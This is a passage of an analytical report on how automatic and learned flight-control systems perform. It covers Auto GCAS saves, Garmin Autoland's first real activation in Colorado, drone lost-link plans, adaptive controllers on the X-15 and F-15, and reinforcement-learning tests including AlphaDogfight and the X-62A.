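Both sides rely on simulators, in which pilots expect trouble. The crews in NASA's experiment met six failures in two days, and after the first few, another could hardly have surprised them. Casner's pilots did much worse when they were not expecting an event, so real crews of any size may do worse than NASA's did. Surprise might harm a lone pilot's performance more than a pair's, but an experiment can't show this if every pilot expects trouble.

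Several of NASA's pilots said that in a real aircraft they would have felt the cabin losing pressure in their ears well before the warning horn sounded. In this respect, the simulator may have made them look worse than they would be in flight.

The experimenters' choices also affected the results. The hydraulic and drive shaft failures came so close to the destination that every crew continued to Albuquerque, so these runs could not show whether a single pilot makes worse decisions about where to land. When the generators failed, crews had a good option because the researchers had put clear weather over Grand Junction and told the controller to mention it to anyone who asked. Even when a simulated failure is new to the crew, someone has already worked out what it does to the aircraft, which no one has done for a real unlisted failure.

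## How automatic systems have performed when no pilot decides

A few automatic systems in service act without waiting for a pilot's decision, and some have operated in real emergencies. The systems described here all follow rules that people wrote. The simplest decides only when to pull a fighter away from the ground, and returns control seconds later. Others choose an airport and land there, or fly a stored route for hours after a radio link fails. A system that makes more decisions relies on more assumptions about the flight, so it can be wrong in more ways.

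### Auto GCAS and the last possible moment

Most F-16 pilots who die in accidents fly an undamaged aircraft into the ground. Investigators call this controlled flight into terrain. In a fighter, it often happens because the pilot has blacked out in a hard turn, has lost track of which way is up, or is concentrating on a target. *Keeping the warfighter safe* (Fabara, 2012) reports that the US Air Force had 34 such F-16 accidents between 1992 and 2004, with 24 deaths.

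Lockheed Martin, NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory (AFRL) developed the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto GCAS, to prevent these accidents. It uses the aircraft's position, its known performance and a digital map of the terrain. The computer keeps predicting the path the aircraft would follow if it began a recovery, and compares that path with the ground ahead. In simplified form, it acts when

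min over s of [z(s) − h(s)] ≤ b

Here z(s) is the predicted height of the aircraft at a distance s along the recovery path, h(s) is the height of the terrain there, and b is a safety buffer. While the path clears the ground by more than b, the system does nothing. When the clearance shrinks to b, the autopilot rolls the aircraft upright and pulls up at about 5 g (five times the force of gravity) until it is clear of the terrain. The pilot can stop the manoeuvre at any time. A disoriented pilot can also start a recovery by hand.

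The strength of the pull determines how long the system can wait. For a steady pull at constant speed V, from a dive at angle γ to level flight, the height lost is

(V² / g) · ln[(n − cos γ) / (n − 1)]

where n is the pull in multiples of g. Suppose a fighter is diving at 45 degrees at 390 knots and takes 1.5 seconds to roll upright first. These are invented figures, but they give a sense of the heights involved:

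| Recovery | Height needed |
|---|---|
| Automatic, 5 g | About 1,600 feet |
| Pilot who reacts to a warning after 3 seconds, 5 g | About 3,000 feet |
| Automatic, 2 g | About 4,100 feet |

A warning has to come early enough for a person to react, so it often sounds when the pilot already has the situation under control. Pilots learn to ignore such warnings or switch them off. An automatic recovery doesn't need the extra three seconds for a person to react, so it can wait until almost any pilot who was going to pull up would have done so. The readings are much less ambiguous by then. At 5,000 feet, they may be identical for an alert pilot on a bombing run and an unconscious one, but hardly any alert pilot would still be diving at 1,600 feet.

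Such a simple rule works here because the right action for the computer is the same whether the pilot is unconscious, confused or distracted.

### Counting the saves

The Air Force began using Auto GCAS in 2014. In December 2026, the head of Lockheed Martin's Israeli division said it had saved at least 13 pilots and 12 F-16s, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Израильские F-16 оснастят американской системой предотвращения столкновения с землей* (2026). Lockheed Martin's web page *Auto GCAS* gives the same total. AFRL's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* lists 12 pilots and 11 aircraft saved, and an earlier AFRL count, from July 2020, was 11 pilots and 10 aircraft. The total has risen by only two aircraft in more than six years, either because close calls have become rarer or because the published figures lag behind.

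Automatic systems have almost certainly saved some pilots who passed out. Popular Science describes two F-16 pilots who lost consciousness over the Nevada Test and Training Range in January and July 2020. The system took over at about 2,600 feet above the ground in the first case and 4,000 feet in the second, and the Air Force Safety Center credited it with saving both pilots. In an earlier case, a student pilot training with the Arizona Air National Guard passed out in a high-speed manoeuvre. The system rolled the aircraft upright, and the student woke up during the recovery and pulled up harder.

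Before the system entered service, the Air Force expected it to save 14 aircraft and 10 pilots over the remaining life of the F-16. It has so far saved nearly 14 aircraft and more than 10 pilots, so the forecast was not too optimistic.

A success rate is harder to work out. AFRL estimates that the system can prevent 98 per cent of F-16 deaths from flight into terrain, but a list of saves can't confirm this because it omits the system's failures. Even 12 successes in 12 attempts would only show, at 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails less than 22 per cent of the time. The old accident rate can't confirm the estimate either, because the fleet and its flying have changed since 2004 and not every F-16 had the system from the start. At the old rate of 34 accidents in 13 years, the Air Force would have had about 31 more in the system's first 12 years of service, compared with 12 credited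 saves.

The Air Force fielded Auto GCAS on the F-35 in 2019. The US Navy's Super Hornets already had equipment that warns pilots about terrain but leaves them to act. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Looking to Add AGCAS to Super Hornets and Growlers* (2025) reported that the Navy said in its 2026 budget request that an automatic system could have prevented several fatal F/A-18 accidents over two decades. Aviation Week's *U.S. Navy Set To Install Auto GCAS For F/A-18E/Fs, EA-18s* confirms that the Navy will begin installing it, and Israel plans to fit it to its F-16s.

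### When the power fails

Auto GCAS depends on accurate data about the aircraft's position, its attitude and the terrain. On 6 May 2023, an F-16 took off into rain and thick cloud from Osan Air Base in South Korea and lost part of its electrical power 11 seconds later. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Electrical Issue, Poor Weather Led to Fiery F-16 Crash in S. Korea* (2024) summarises the official investigation. In less than 30 seconds, the aircraft lost its inertial navigation system, the horizon lines on its head-up display, its radio contact and Auto GCAS, and no warning messages appeared.

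The pilot realised that the main horizon display was wrong and briefly flew by eye through a gap in the clouds. Back in cloud, he tried the standby display, but that was wrong too, and he couldn't work out where the horizon was by comparing the two. When the aircraft came out of the cloud, it was too low and too steep to recover. He ejected at 710 feet, less than three minutes after take-off, and survived.

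The system exists to help disoriented pilots in descending aircraft. But the fault that disoriented this pilot had also disabled the system, including the recovery that a pilot can start by hand, so Auto GCAS gave no protection.

The investigators never found out what caused the power loss, and did not blame the pilot. Having a person on board did not save the aircraft. The pilot's only source of information that the computers lacked was the view outside, which was no use in cloud.

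### The same idea in a light aircraft

Light aircraft also fly into hillsides, often with a terrain warning system on board. In *14 CFR Part 23 Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) Certification*, written for the FAA, LeClair, Stone and Winiecki (2024) worked out how a manufacturer could get a civil version of the military system approved. They adopted three principles from the military system: do no harm, do not interfere, and prevent collisions. Avoiding harm comes first because a false pull-up could cause an accident on an otherwise safe flight.

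The proposed system would detect the threat, alert the pilot, engage the autopilot to climb and manoeuvre away, and stop when the aircraft is clear. The pilot could disconnect it at any time. The collision-avoidance software would be separate from the parts of the autopilot that limit its commands, so a fault in the software could command an unnecessary climb but could not move the controls to their limits.

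Civil autopilots generally pull less than 2 g, but the low speed of light aircraft makes up for much of this limitation. By the formula used for the F-16, a light aircraft descending at 10 degrees at 117 knots loses less than 40 feet in a 1.5 g pull. Its bigger problem is that it may not be able to climb steeply enough to clear a mountain, so the software must also consider turning away. LeClair and colleagues found that including several escape paths made a gentler system practical.

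They tested an experimental version on 53 flights totalling 61.3 hours. It avoided the terrain in re-creations of real accidents and rarely activated unnecessarily, even at 500 feet above the ground. The tests also exposed critical deficiencies in the software, but 61 hours is far too little to measure rare faults. Their case for approval therefore depends partly on accepting more risk than usual from a system that acts only when the likely alternative is a fatal crash. The FAA had already accepted a similar argument for a system with much more to decide.

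### Garmin's Emergency Autoland

In October 1999, a Learjet carrying the golfer Payne Stewart flew on for nearly four hours with nobody answering the radio, then crashed in South Dakota. All six people on board died. The NTSB concluded that the aircraft had lost cabin pressure and the pilots had been incapacitated. According to The Air Current, an aviation news service, the accident led the avionics manufacturer Garmin to develop Emergency Autoland.

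The FAA first certified Autoland in 2020, on a single-engine turboprop. By June 2026, more than 2,000 aircraft had it, from small piston aircraft to twin-engine jets, according to AIN's *Emergency Autoland Reshaping General Aviation Market* (2026). Many owners fly without a second pilot, so a passenger may be the only other person on board.

FAA's *Emergency Autoland Overview*, written for other pilots who might meet one of these aircraft, lists three ways to activate it:

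- Someone on board presses a button.
- The system detects erratic flying, steadies the aircraft and checks whether the pilot responds. If there is no input, Autoland takes over.
- The cabin loses pressure and a separate function, Emergency Descent Mode, brings the aircraft down to where people can breathe. The system then checks for a response in the same way.

The automatic triggers infer incapacity from an abnormal situation followed by a lack of pilot input, rather than detecting it directly. This is sensible because a healthy pilot in trouble usually makes some input.

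Once active, Autoland holds the wings level, or climbs if there is terrain nearby, while it chooses an airport. It selects only from airports with a published satellite-navigation approach, compares their weather, wind and runway length, and prefers those with a control tower. It broadcasts a distress call, then waits 25 seconds before announcing its destination so that controllers can start moving other traffic. It avoids known terrain, obstacles and serious weather on the way. At the airport, it flies the approach, lowers the wheels and flaps, lands, brakes to a stop on the runway and shuts down the engines.

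Choosing the airport is outer-loop work, and Autoland does it with a fixed list of considerations. According to the FAA's overview, the system does not check notices of closed runways, receive reports of poor braking, follow controllers' instructions or look for other aircraft. It has no information about people or vehicles on the runway, and Garmin did not program it to abandon a landing and go around. If a truck had stalled on the runway, as in Mosier's example, a safe landing would depend on a controller getting somebody to move it. If the satellite signal disappears, the aircraft flies straight ahead and does not try to land until the signal returns.

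### Why a less reliable system could be acceptable

Airliners have landed themselves in fog for decades, using two or three copies of the important equipment and special installations at the airport. Garmin thought that meeting airliner standards would make its system too expensive for small aircraft. Phil Straub, who runs its aviation division, told The Air Current that the company had not aimed for the airliner standard of 10⁻⁹, because an aircraft that has lost its crew has little chance of a good outcome anyway. The FAA and its European counterpart largely agreed. Neither Garmin nor the FAA would say which requirements they had relaxed.

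The argument is sound as long as the pilots really can't fly. Suppose Autoland fails on one emergency landing in 100, an invented figure that may be much too high. If an aircraft with no able pilot would otherwise almost certainly crash, Autoland cuts the chance of a crash from nearly 100 per cent to 1 per cent. But if a healthy crew would crash in only one such emergency in 10,000, handing over to Autoland would make a crash 100 times more likely.

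| Who could otherwise fly the aircraft | Chance of a crash without Autoland | Chance of a crash with Autoland |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Nearly 100 in 100 | 1 in 100 |
| A crew in serious difficulty | 1 in 20 | 1 in 100 |
| A healthy crew with a manageable problem | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |

The King Air's flight manual supplement limits Autoland to emergencies caused by pilot incapacitation and prohibits it in normal operations. Autoland's safety case depends on the inference that the pilots are incapacitated.

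### Colorado, 20 December 2025

The first real emergency did not fit that assumption. A Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engine turboprop, had left Aspen, Colorado, with two pilots and no passengers. It suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet, and the pilots put on their oxygen masks at once. According to the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, Emergency Descent Mode and Autoland then engaged automatically, as Garmin had designed them to.

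Autoland selected Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver. Thurber's *Garmin Autoland Logs First In-service Activation* reconstructs what happened next from radio recordings, a flight track and a witness. The synthetic voice announced "pilot incapacitation" and a landing in 19 minutes on runway 30 right. Another pilot, who had just left the airport, heard this several times on the emergency frequency. He then heard a man, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, say they had lost cabin pressure. The man went quiet after a couple of calls.

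The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a working radio. He cleared it to land on any runway, told other pilots that the airport was closed, and kept them waiting. The King Air flew a wide circle to the south-east, lined up with the runway it had announced, and landed at about 2:20 p.m. Nobody was hurt. The next day, a crew flew it to Oklahoma City at 11,000 feet, low enough to fly without pressurizing the cabin.

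Both pilots had been conscious throughout. Buffalo River said they had decided to leave Autoland engaged because they were in cloud, over mountains, in icing conditions, and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The company also mentioned the system's "binary (all-or-nothing) function". The pilots were watching the system and ready to take over. The company cited the rule that lets a captain depart from other rules in an emergency.

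AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* quoted an early FAA statement that the pilot had lost contact with air traffic control and that the agency was investigating. The explanation of the crew's decision comes from their employer, not an official finding, and the employer had good reason to present the decision favourably.

### A good landing from a wrong inference

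The Colorado landing was a clear success as a test of the flying. The system chose a usable airport, flew over difficult terrain in bad weather, and landed a twin-engine aircraft, the first time anyone had seen it do so in a real emergency. One success is little evidence of how often the system would work, but Garmin had flight-tested it for years and had made its first fully automatic landing in early 2016.

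The announcement of incapacitation was false. An automatic system can receive the same inputs from a crew that has passed out as from one that has decided to leave the controls alone. It isn't publicly known whether the Colorado crew responded to the system's checks.

If Autoland activates when the pilot is conscious, an airport closes for a while and the crew has to put up with the system or cancel it. Failing to activate when the pilot is unconscious is far worse, because everyone aboard may die. A designer who has to choose should therefore accept many false alarms to avoid one missed emergency. The rule that triggered Autoland in Colorado was not a bad one, even though it gave the wrong result there.

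But false alarms still cause problems in this design. In a radio recording, one of the King Air's pilots said that they could talk only on the emergency frequency, and another voice said that changing frequency would mean cancelling Autoland. The crew apparently could not control the radio normally while Autoland was flying. Controllers therefore had to plan for unconscious pilots, although two conscious pilots were aboard and could have explained the problem. A control that let a pilot confirm being conscious without disengaging Autoland would have supplied the missing information.

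Garmin had worried about the opposite situation, in which frightened passengers press things they shouldn't. It designed the touchscreen to keep their hands away from the flight controls and the autopilot disconnect button. Straub said that Garmin had made the system work even if the pilots could do nothing, but had not meant to exclude pilots who could still function. The company later said it would learn from each activation.

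By the reasoning in the table, the crew should have left Autoland on only if it was less likely than they were to lose the aircraft. The weather, the ice and an unexplained fault all counted against flying by hand, but the crew had little basis for judging how likely Autoland was to lose the aircraft. The manual supplement described the system only in outline and did not mention that it couldn't go around, and few operators, if any, had trained their pilots to supervise it. The Air Current argues that if the landing had gone wrong, people would almost certainly have blamed the pilots, whether or not they had been given the information they needed to supervise the system properly.

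The crew made the most important decision of this flight by choosing not to intervene.

### Lost link: a plan made before take-off

A remotely piloted aircraft needs a plan for losing its radio link, because without it the pilot can no longer make decisions for the aircraft. On large drones, the crew load this plan before takeoff and may update it during the flight. It typically specifies how long to wait for the link to return, what altitude to climb to, which route to follow and where to circle. If the link doesn't return, the aircraft may land itself, if equipped to do so, or fly to an area where a crash is unlikely to hurt anyone.

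The trigger is simple because a computer can easily tell when it has stopped receiving a signal. The plan is also predictable, so air traffic controllers who know it can clear the route. A drone that worked out its own route might find a better one, but nobody on the ground would know where it was going.

The stored plan was based on how people expected the flight to go, and it may no longer be safe. A thunderstorm may now be sitting over the holding point. The first leg may have been safe when the drone was on one side of a mountain ridge, but run into the ridge from the other side. A drone that cruises at 150 knots needs two hours to fly 300 nautical miles home in still air, but three hours against a 50-knot headwind, and it may not have the fuel. A remote pilot would notice these changes and choose something else, but the stored plan takes effect only when the remote pilot can't do so.

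The plan may also assume that the aircraft still works. On 25 April 2006, a Predator B patrolling the border for US Customs and Border Protection crashed near Nogales, Arizona. The NTSB found that the pilot's console had locked up, so he switched control to the console beside it without first matching the lever positions. One lever was in a position that cut off the engine's fuel.

The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. He shut down the ground station's link so that the aircraft would start its lost-link plan, which was to climb to 15,000 feet and fly a set route until someone regained contact. The engine had stopped, so the aircraft could not climb. It sank below the ground antenna's line of sight, and attempts to restore the link failed. Nobody was hurt.

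The NTSB attributed the accident mainly to the pilot's failure to follow the checklist when he changed consoles, not to the lost-link program. The program still contributed, because the pilot relied on it for a problem it could not solve. When the signal was lost, it commanded a climb that was impossible without an engine, and the broken link made the real fault harder to find. A pilot on board would probably have heard the engine stop.

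### Comparing the accident rates of drones and fighters

Large military drones had a poor accident record at first. In US Defense Department figures from the early 2000s, the Predator had about 32 serious accidents per 100,000 flight hours, compared with roughly three for the F-16. Over the following decade, the rate for the Air Force's large drones fell below ten, much closer to the rate for its fighters.

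The early gap partly reflects how the Predator was built, used and flown, so it doesn't measure the effect of removing the pilot. The aircraft had one engine and few backup systems because the Air Force wanted it to be cheap enough to lose. Commanders could also send it into weather or danger that they would not have accepted with someone on board. It still had a pilot, and Air Force crews landed it by hand, watching a camera picture from the nose, without the feel of the aircraft or a view to the side. Some of the accidents therefore show how hard remote manual flying is, which is an argument for automating the landing.

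Measuring by flight hours also distorts the comparison. Suppose a drone flies for 20 hours at a time and a fighter for an hour and a half. In 100,000 hours, the drone lands 5,000 times and the fighter about 67,000 times, so a rate per hour favours the drone if landings are the dangerous part. Fighters also spend many of their hours in hard manoeuvres, while a surveillance drone mostly flies in circles.

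Class A, the most serious class of accident, includes accidents above a cost threshold, which rose from $1 million to $2 million in 2009 and to $2.5 million in 2019. This alone would lower the rate slightly. The fall in the drones' rate is too large to come only from changes in how accidents are counted, but the figures don't separate the effect of better software from the effects of better engines, training and maintenance.

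### Cargo flights and a remote pilot in command

Civil companies want automatic flight to be routine, so they can't use Garmin's argument that the aircraft would otherwise crash. Reliable Robotics is developing an autopilot for the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft often used for cargo. The autopilot would stay engaged from taxiing to landing. In November 2023, the company flew a Caravan with nobody on board while a remote pilot supervised.

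The company intends the system to be used first with a pilot in the cockpit and later with one on the ground. Brandon Suarez, a vice president, told The Air Current that the remote pilot will remain responsible and accountable for the flight, partly because aviation already works that way and the company does not want to change it. The computers would close the inner loops and fly the route. The remote pilot would still close the outer loop by understanding the aircraft's condition and changing its instructions when necessary. Because the system is for normal use, the company is designing it to meet the existing standards for small aircraft and automatic landing, without the concessions that Garmin received.

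Joby, which develops electric air taxis, kept a safety pilot on board for its transcontinental flight to take over if the automation did something wrong, so a person still had the final decision about whether to continue. Such a flight can show that the automation can handle a long journey, but how well it shows this depends on how often the safety pilot had to step in, and why.

### What automation could prevent

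Companies that sell automatic flight argue that it would remove the errors that cause most deaths in small aircraft, particularly loss of control and flight into terrain. Both are largely inner-loop or monitoring failures. For example, a pilot lets the speed drop in a turn, or descends in cloud without noticing a hill. A computer can hold the speed and continually compare the aircraft's height with the terrain on a map.

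Anna Dietrich, a consultant on aviation policy, told The Air Current that automating every task needed for a function is generally safer than automating only some of them, because it leaves fewer opportunities for miscommunication between people and machines. Modern engine controls, for example, manage fuel flow and power without the pilot's help. By contrast, the crew of the A320 that crashed near Strasbourg had to enter a number whose effect depended on the selected mode, which they had not checked.

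There is good evidence that automatic systems can prevent flight into terrain. Auto GCAS has saved unconscious pilots from hitting the ground, and the light-aircraft trials suggest that a gentler version could work with civil autopilots. The evidence that automatic systems can prevent loss of control comes more from engineering than from recorded saves. Automatic limits on speed and bank should prevent many such accidents, but the Qantas A330 pitched down because its protections acted on false data.

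Neither kind of evidence shows that an aircraft would be safer without a pilot. Auto GCAS prevents one kind of accident while a pilot does everything else, so its saves add to whatever the pilot contributes. A company that removes the pilot gets the same protection but also has to replace the pilot's decisions about weather, damaged equipment and closed runways. Auto GCAS makes none of these decisions, and Autoland makes only some.

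To show with 95 per cent confidence that its aircraft had a lower fatal accident rate than the FAA's 2019 baseline for general aviation, 0.98 per 100,000 flight hours, a company would need about 306,000 hours without a fatal accident. A fleet of 50 aircraft, each flying 1,000 hours a year, would take just over six years to fly that many. If a safety pilot or remote pilot prevented even one accident during that time, the record would reflect the combined performance of the person and the automation.

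## Tests of adaptive and learned controllers in flight and simulation

Auto GCAS and Autoland follow rules that engineers wrote before take-off. Since the 1960s, engineers have also flown controllers that adjust themselves in flight and, more recently, controllers that learned their behaviour by trial and error. Many of these tests concern the inner loop, where it is easy to measure whether the controller reduces the error. In air combat tests, the controller also chooses the flight path. No controller in the flight tests below had to decide whether the flight should continue.

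| Test | What the controller did | Information it had | Who could step in | What counted as success |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X-15 rocket plane, 1960s | Adjusted how strongly the control surfaces responded | Rotation rates and its own output | The pilot | Good handling at all speeds and altitudes |
| NASA F-15, 2000s | Added corrections to a conventional controller | Sensor readings and commands | The pilot, and automatic limits | Nearly normal handling after a simulated failure |
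| Citation jet, 2022–23 | Followed a set pitch or roll rate | The aircraft's motion and control positions | Pilots on board | Following the set rate |
| Simulated dogfights, 2020 | Flew and aimed a fighter | Exact position and motion of both aircraft | Nobody | Simulated gun hits |
| X-62A dogfights, 2023 | Flew a fighter against a real opponent | No data from sensors tracking the opponent | Two pilots on board | Testing the software safely |
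| X-62A intercepts, 2026 | Flew towards a real target | Live infrared sensor data | Crew on board | Reaching an intercept position |

### The X-15's self-adjusting gains

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft that made nearly 200 flights between 1959 and 1968. It flew so high and fast that the effect of its control surfaces changed enormously during a flight. A controller multiplies the error by a number, the gain, to decide how far to move a surface. It needs a high gain in thin air, but in dense air the same gain raises the crossover frequency, uses up the phase margin and makes the aircraft oscillate.

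Engineers could have stored a table of gains for every speed and altitude. Instead, they fitted one of the three X-15s with the MH-96, a Honeywell controller that found a suitable gain in flight. Dydek, Annaswamy and Lavretsky (2008), in *Adaptive Control and the NASA X–15 Program*, reconstructed its rule as

y = |filtered controller output| − k_set

The filter picks out oscillations of about half a cycle per second, where the designers expected instability to appear, and k_set is the largest oscillation they would accept. The MH-96 lowered the gain when y was positive and raised it again when y was negative, which kept the gain as high as possible without letting the aircraft become unstable. Pilots generally rated this X-15 at least as highly as the two with fixed gains, especially during re-entry.

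On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance slightly degraded the controls as the aircraft climbed through 85,000 feet. The pilot, Michael Adams, switched to backups. The aircraft's heading slowly drifted, and at its peak altitude of 266,000 feet the nose pointed 15 degrees to the right of its path. The aircraft went into a spin at five times the speed of sound. Adams recovered from the spin at 118,000 feet, but the aircraft was upside down and diving. The MH-96 began a steady oscillation that prevented further recovery. The aircraft broke up at about 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

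The MH-96 removed the last chance of stopping this sequence, though it did not start it. Its rule had worked well for years on an aircraft whose controls responded as the designers expected. Dydek and colleagues simulated the electrical fault as an 80 per cent loss of effectiveness in one control surface. With the MH-96, the simulated aircraft drifted, left its planned path and spun, and the adaptive gains oscillated. A modern adaptive controller, designed with a mathematical guarantee of stability, completed the simulated flight with the same fault.

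They concluded that with a modern controller all of the X-15's flights would have been safe, which is much more than one simulation can support. They had no recorded flight data from the accident and worked from the radio transcript, so the 80 per cent figure is an assumption. Their simulated aircraft also never recovered from the spin, although the real one did.

### NASA's neural-network F-15

In the 2000s, NASA flew a modified F-15 in which a neural network assisted a conventional controller. A reference model calculated how a healthy aircraft should respond to the pilot, and the conventional controller moved the surfaces to match it. The network learned during the flight to correct the errors that remained. Larson, Burken and colleagues (2009), in *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, give its correction as

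u_ad = Wᵀ · B_a

B_a contains combinations of sensor readings and commands, and W contains the network's weights, which change according to

dW/dt = −G · (Z · B_a + L · |Z| · W)

Z measures the error, and G sets how quickly the network learns. The term with L pulls the weights back towards zero, which helps stop them growing without limit.

The pilot could choose a simulated failure from a cockpit menu. One set of options locked the left stabilator, half of the horizontal tail, at up to 4 degrees in either direction. Another multiplied a signal to the canards, small surfaces ahead of the wings, by a number from −0.5 to 0.8, with negative numbers reversing the signal. The network had to adapt quickly enough to help the pilot, without jolting the aircraft while it learned. Because engineers had chosen every failure in advance, the tests could show whether the network adapted to those failures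 but not how it would perform in others.

The network ran on a single computer with no backup, and the engineers were most worried that it would suddenly command a surface to move as far as it could. The software therefore switched back to the conventional controller if the aircraft exceeded set limits. In one test with such a command, the software switched at 6 g, but the aircraft's momentum carried it to about 10.5 g. In a similar test in roll, the aircraft never reached the limit, so the software did not switch. Larson and colleagues report that a new limiter in the flight-control software kept the acceleration to about 2.3 g.

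Pilots could also interact badly with the network. Nguyen (2018), in *Verification and Validation Challenges for Adaptive Flight Control*, lists pilot-induced oscillations, in which a pilot's own corrections keep the aircraft swinging, in this programme. A pilot learning how an aircraft responds may correct too much or too little if the network is changing that response at the same time. Nguyen also warns that faster learning can reduce the delay an adaptive system tolerates before it becomes unstable, and that "incorrect learning is worse than no learning at all". A clear case of incorrect learning later occurred on a research jet.

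### Reinforcement learning on a research jet

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. At each step, the controller receives the state of its environment, such as the aircraft's speed and bank angle, and chooses an action, such as moving the ailerons. The environment returns a new state and a reward, a number that might be higher when the tracking error is smaller. Nobody tells the controller which action was right. The training program adjusts the policy π, the rule for choosing actions, to make the expected total reward as large as possible:

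π* = argmax_π E[Σ_t γᵗ · r_t]

Here r_t is the reward at step t, and γ is a number just below 1 that gives later rewards less weight. Engineers usually run the trials in simulation, where crashes do no damage, and then freeze the policy. Some methods learn during the flight instead.

Konatala, Milz and colleagues (2024), in *Flight Testing Reinforcement-Learning-Based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws on CS-25-Class Aircraft*, describe tests of a controller that learns during flight. Researchers from the German Aerospace Center and Delft University of Technology tested it on a Cessna Citation II, a twin-engine business jet. They reset the controller after every trial, so it started each one with no knowledge of the aircraft. It first spent up to 25 seconds learning how the aircraft responded to the control surfaces, then learned to follow a pitch rate or a roll rate that a computer had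 set. It controlled only one axis at a time.

Of the 21 trials, 16 met the specifications. Four of the eight trials in November 2022 failed, but only one of the 13 in August 2023 did. The last 11 trials all succeeded, after the researchers had switched to a version that kept learning throughout the manoeuvre. With so few trials, that version's true failure rate could still be as high as 24 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The specifications were also fairly lenient, since the response oscillated in some of the successful trials.

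In two of the failed trials, the controller learned the aircraft's response with the wrong sign. The danger is easy to see in a simplified controller that estimates how much effect a surface has and divides its command by that estimate. The error e then changes according to

de/dt = −k · (b / b̂) · e

Here b is the true effect, b̂ is the estimate, and k sets how strongly the controller corrects errors. With a correct estimate and k equal to 2 per second, the error halves about every 0.35 seconds. If the estimate is double the true effect, the error takes about 0.7 seconds to halve, which may be acceptable. If the estimate has the right size but the wrong sign, the error doubles about every 0.35 seconds. A fixed controller that an engineer had set up for this aircraft would have had the correct sign.

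Konatala and colleagues also tested the controller with the landing gear down and with the flaps at 15 and 40 degrees. It followed the roll commands each time, though with slight oscillation at 40 degrees, and its parameters changed to suit each configuration. But the pilots changed the configuration and steadied the aircraft before switching the controller on, and it then learned from scratch. These trials showed that it could learn to control the aircraft in several configurations, which is easier than coping with a sudden failure during a manoeuvre.

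Engineers also use "outer loop" to mean controlling a drone's position along a path that people have already chosen. Saj, Vemuri and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Outer-Loop Control of Quadrotors via Reinforcement Learning*, flew real four-rotor drones around a figure of eight. Their learned controller lagged less and followed the path more accurately than a conventional one, particularly on fast runs. This is good evidence for learned path-following, but the controller did not choose the path.

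### Simulated dogfights

In air combat, a controller has to choose its flight path as well as follow it. DARPA, the US military's advanced research agency, selected eight teams to develop programs for gun fights between two simulated F-16s. *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022) describes the final in August 2020. A program from Heron Systems beat Lockheed Martin's 16 to 4 and then beat a graduate of the Air Force's F-16 weapons instructor course 5 to 0.

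The Lockheed Martin program also beat a graduate of that course 5 to 0. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning for Air Combat at DARPA's AlphaDogfight Trials* (Pope, Ide and colleagues, 2021), its developers explain that the simulator supplied the exact position, velocity and attitude of both aircraft, with no sensor noise. The program could act on these 50 times a second. It damaged its opponent whenever the opponent was within a narrow cone ahead of its nose and between 500 and 3,000 feet away. The damage per second was

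D = (3,000 − d) / 2,500

where d is the distance in feet. The rate rises from zero at 3,000 feet to 1 at 500 feet, so getting close was worth a lot.

Lockheed Martin's program had three policies, each trained separately for a different part of the fight, and a fourth that chose between them. The simulator gave rewards so rarely that an untrained policy might never earn any, so the developers added rewards based on expert knowledge. DeMay and colleagues warn that such rewards can encourage unintended behaviour.

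Heron's program won with quick, very accurate shots as the two aircraft met head-on. It had not yet been trained in the rules that keep pilots safe, according to The Washington Times (2024). The human pilot wore a virtual-reality headset designed to show the same information the program had, but still had to read the display and aim by hand. In the fifth fight, the pilot survived the first passes by manoeuvring sharply out of the plane of the fight, but lost.

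The five wins are strong evidence that the program was better than this pilot at the simulated game, but much weaker evidence about real combat, because a real pilot must first find the opponent and may know only roughly where it is. The game's rules also fixed in advance who the enemy was and when to shoot. Aviation Week reported that DARPA's Tim Grayson imagined AI handling the aircraft and its tactical manoeuvres while pilots used their intuition to manage the battle, which would leave the outer-loop judgement to people.

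### The X-62A

In December 2022, AI agents began flying the X-62A, an F-16 modified to test experimental software, according to DARPA's *ACE Program's AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). The following September, one of them flew the X-62A against a human-piloted F-16. The aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other at 1,200 miles per hour. The team started with defensive manoeuvres, moved on to offensive ones and finished with head-on encounters.

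*US Air Force stages dogfights with AI flown fighter jet* (Defense News, 2024) reports that two pilots sat in the X-62A throughout the 21 test flights and never had to take over. Officials would not say how often the AI won. The programme manager, Ryan Hefron, told reporters that the purpose was to show that people could test such agents safely (Defense One, 2024), and the flights achieved this.

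The record of the 21 flights is less useful for estimating how reliable the software is. The team made more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software changes during the flights, according to Edwards Air Force Base, where the tests took place. Flying Magazine's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft* reports that engineers retrained the AI daily and often flew a new version the next morning. The flights therefore tested many controllers, some perhaps only once.

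*Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025) pointed out that the X-62A still had no real-world sensors for tracking opponents and that its opponents were cooperative. The Air Force addressed the lack of sensors in April 2026 by flying the X-62A with a pod that tracked a T-38 training jet by its infrared radiation. The pod sent the data to an AI agent, which flew the X-62A into position to intercept. The agent made 27 intercepts in eight flights, according to Lockheed Martin's *Skunk Works® Advances Sensor-Powered AI Fighter Intercept* (2026). The announcement does not give the number of attempts, so the success rate can't be calculated from it.

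The intercepts are nevertheless an important advance on the simulated dogfights, because the agent acted on measurements from a real sensor. The Air Force revealed them in August, along with a second set of tests that D'Urso (2026) describes in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*. In those tests, engineers installed an agent from another supplier and tried stricter safety rules to keep autonomous aircraft within limits set by their users, according to EIN Presswire's *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades* (2026).

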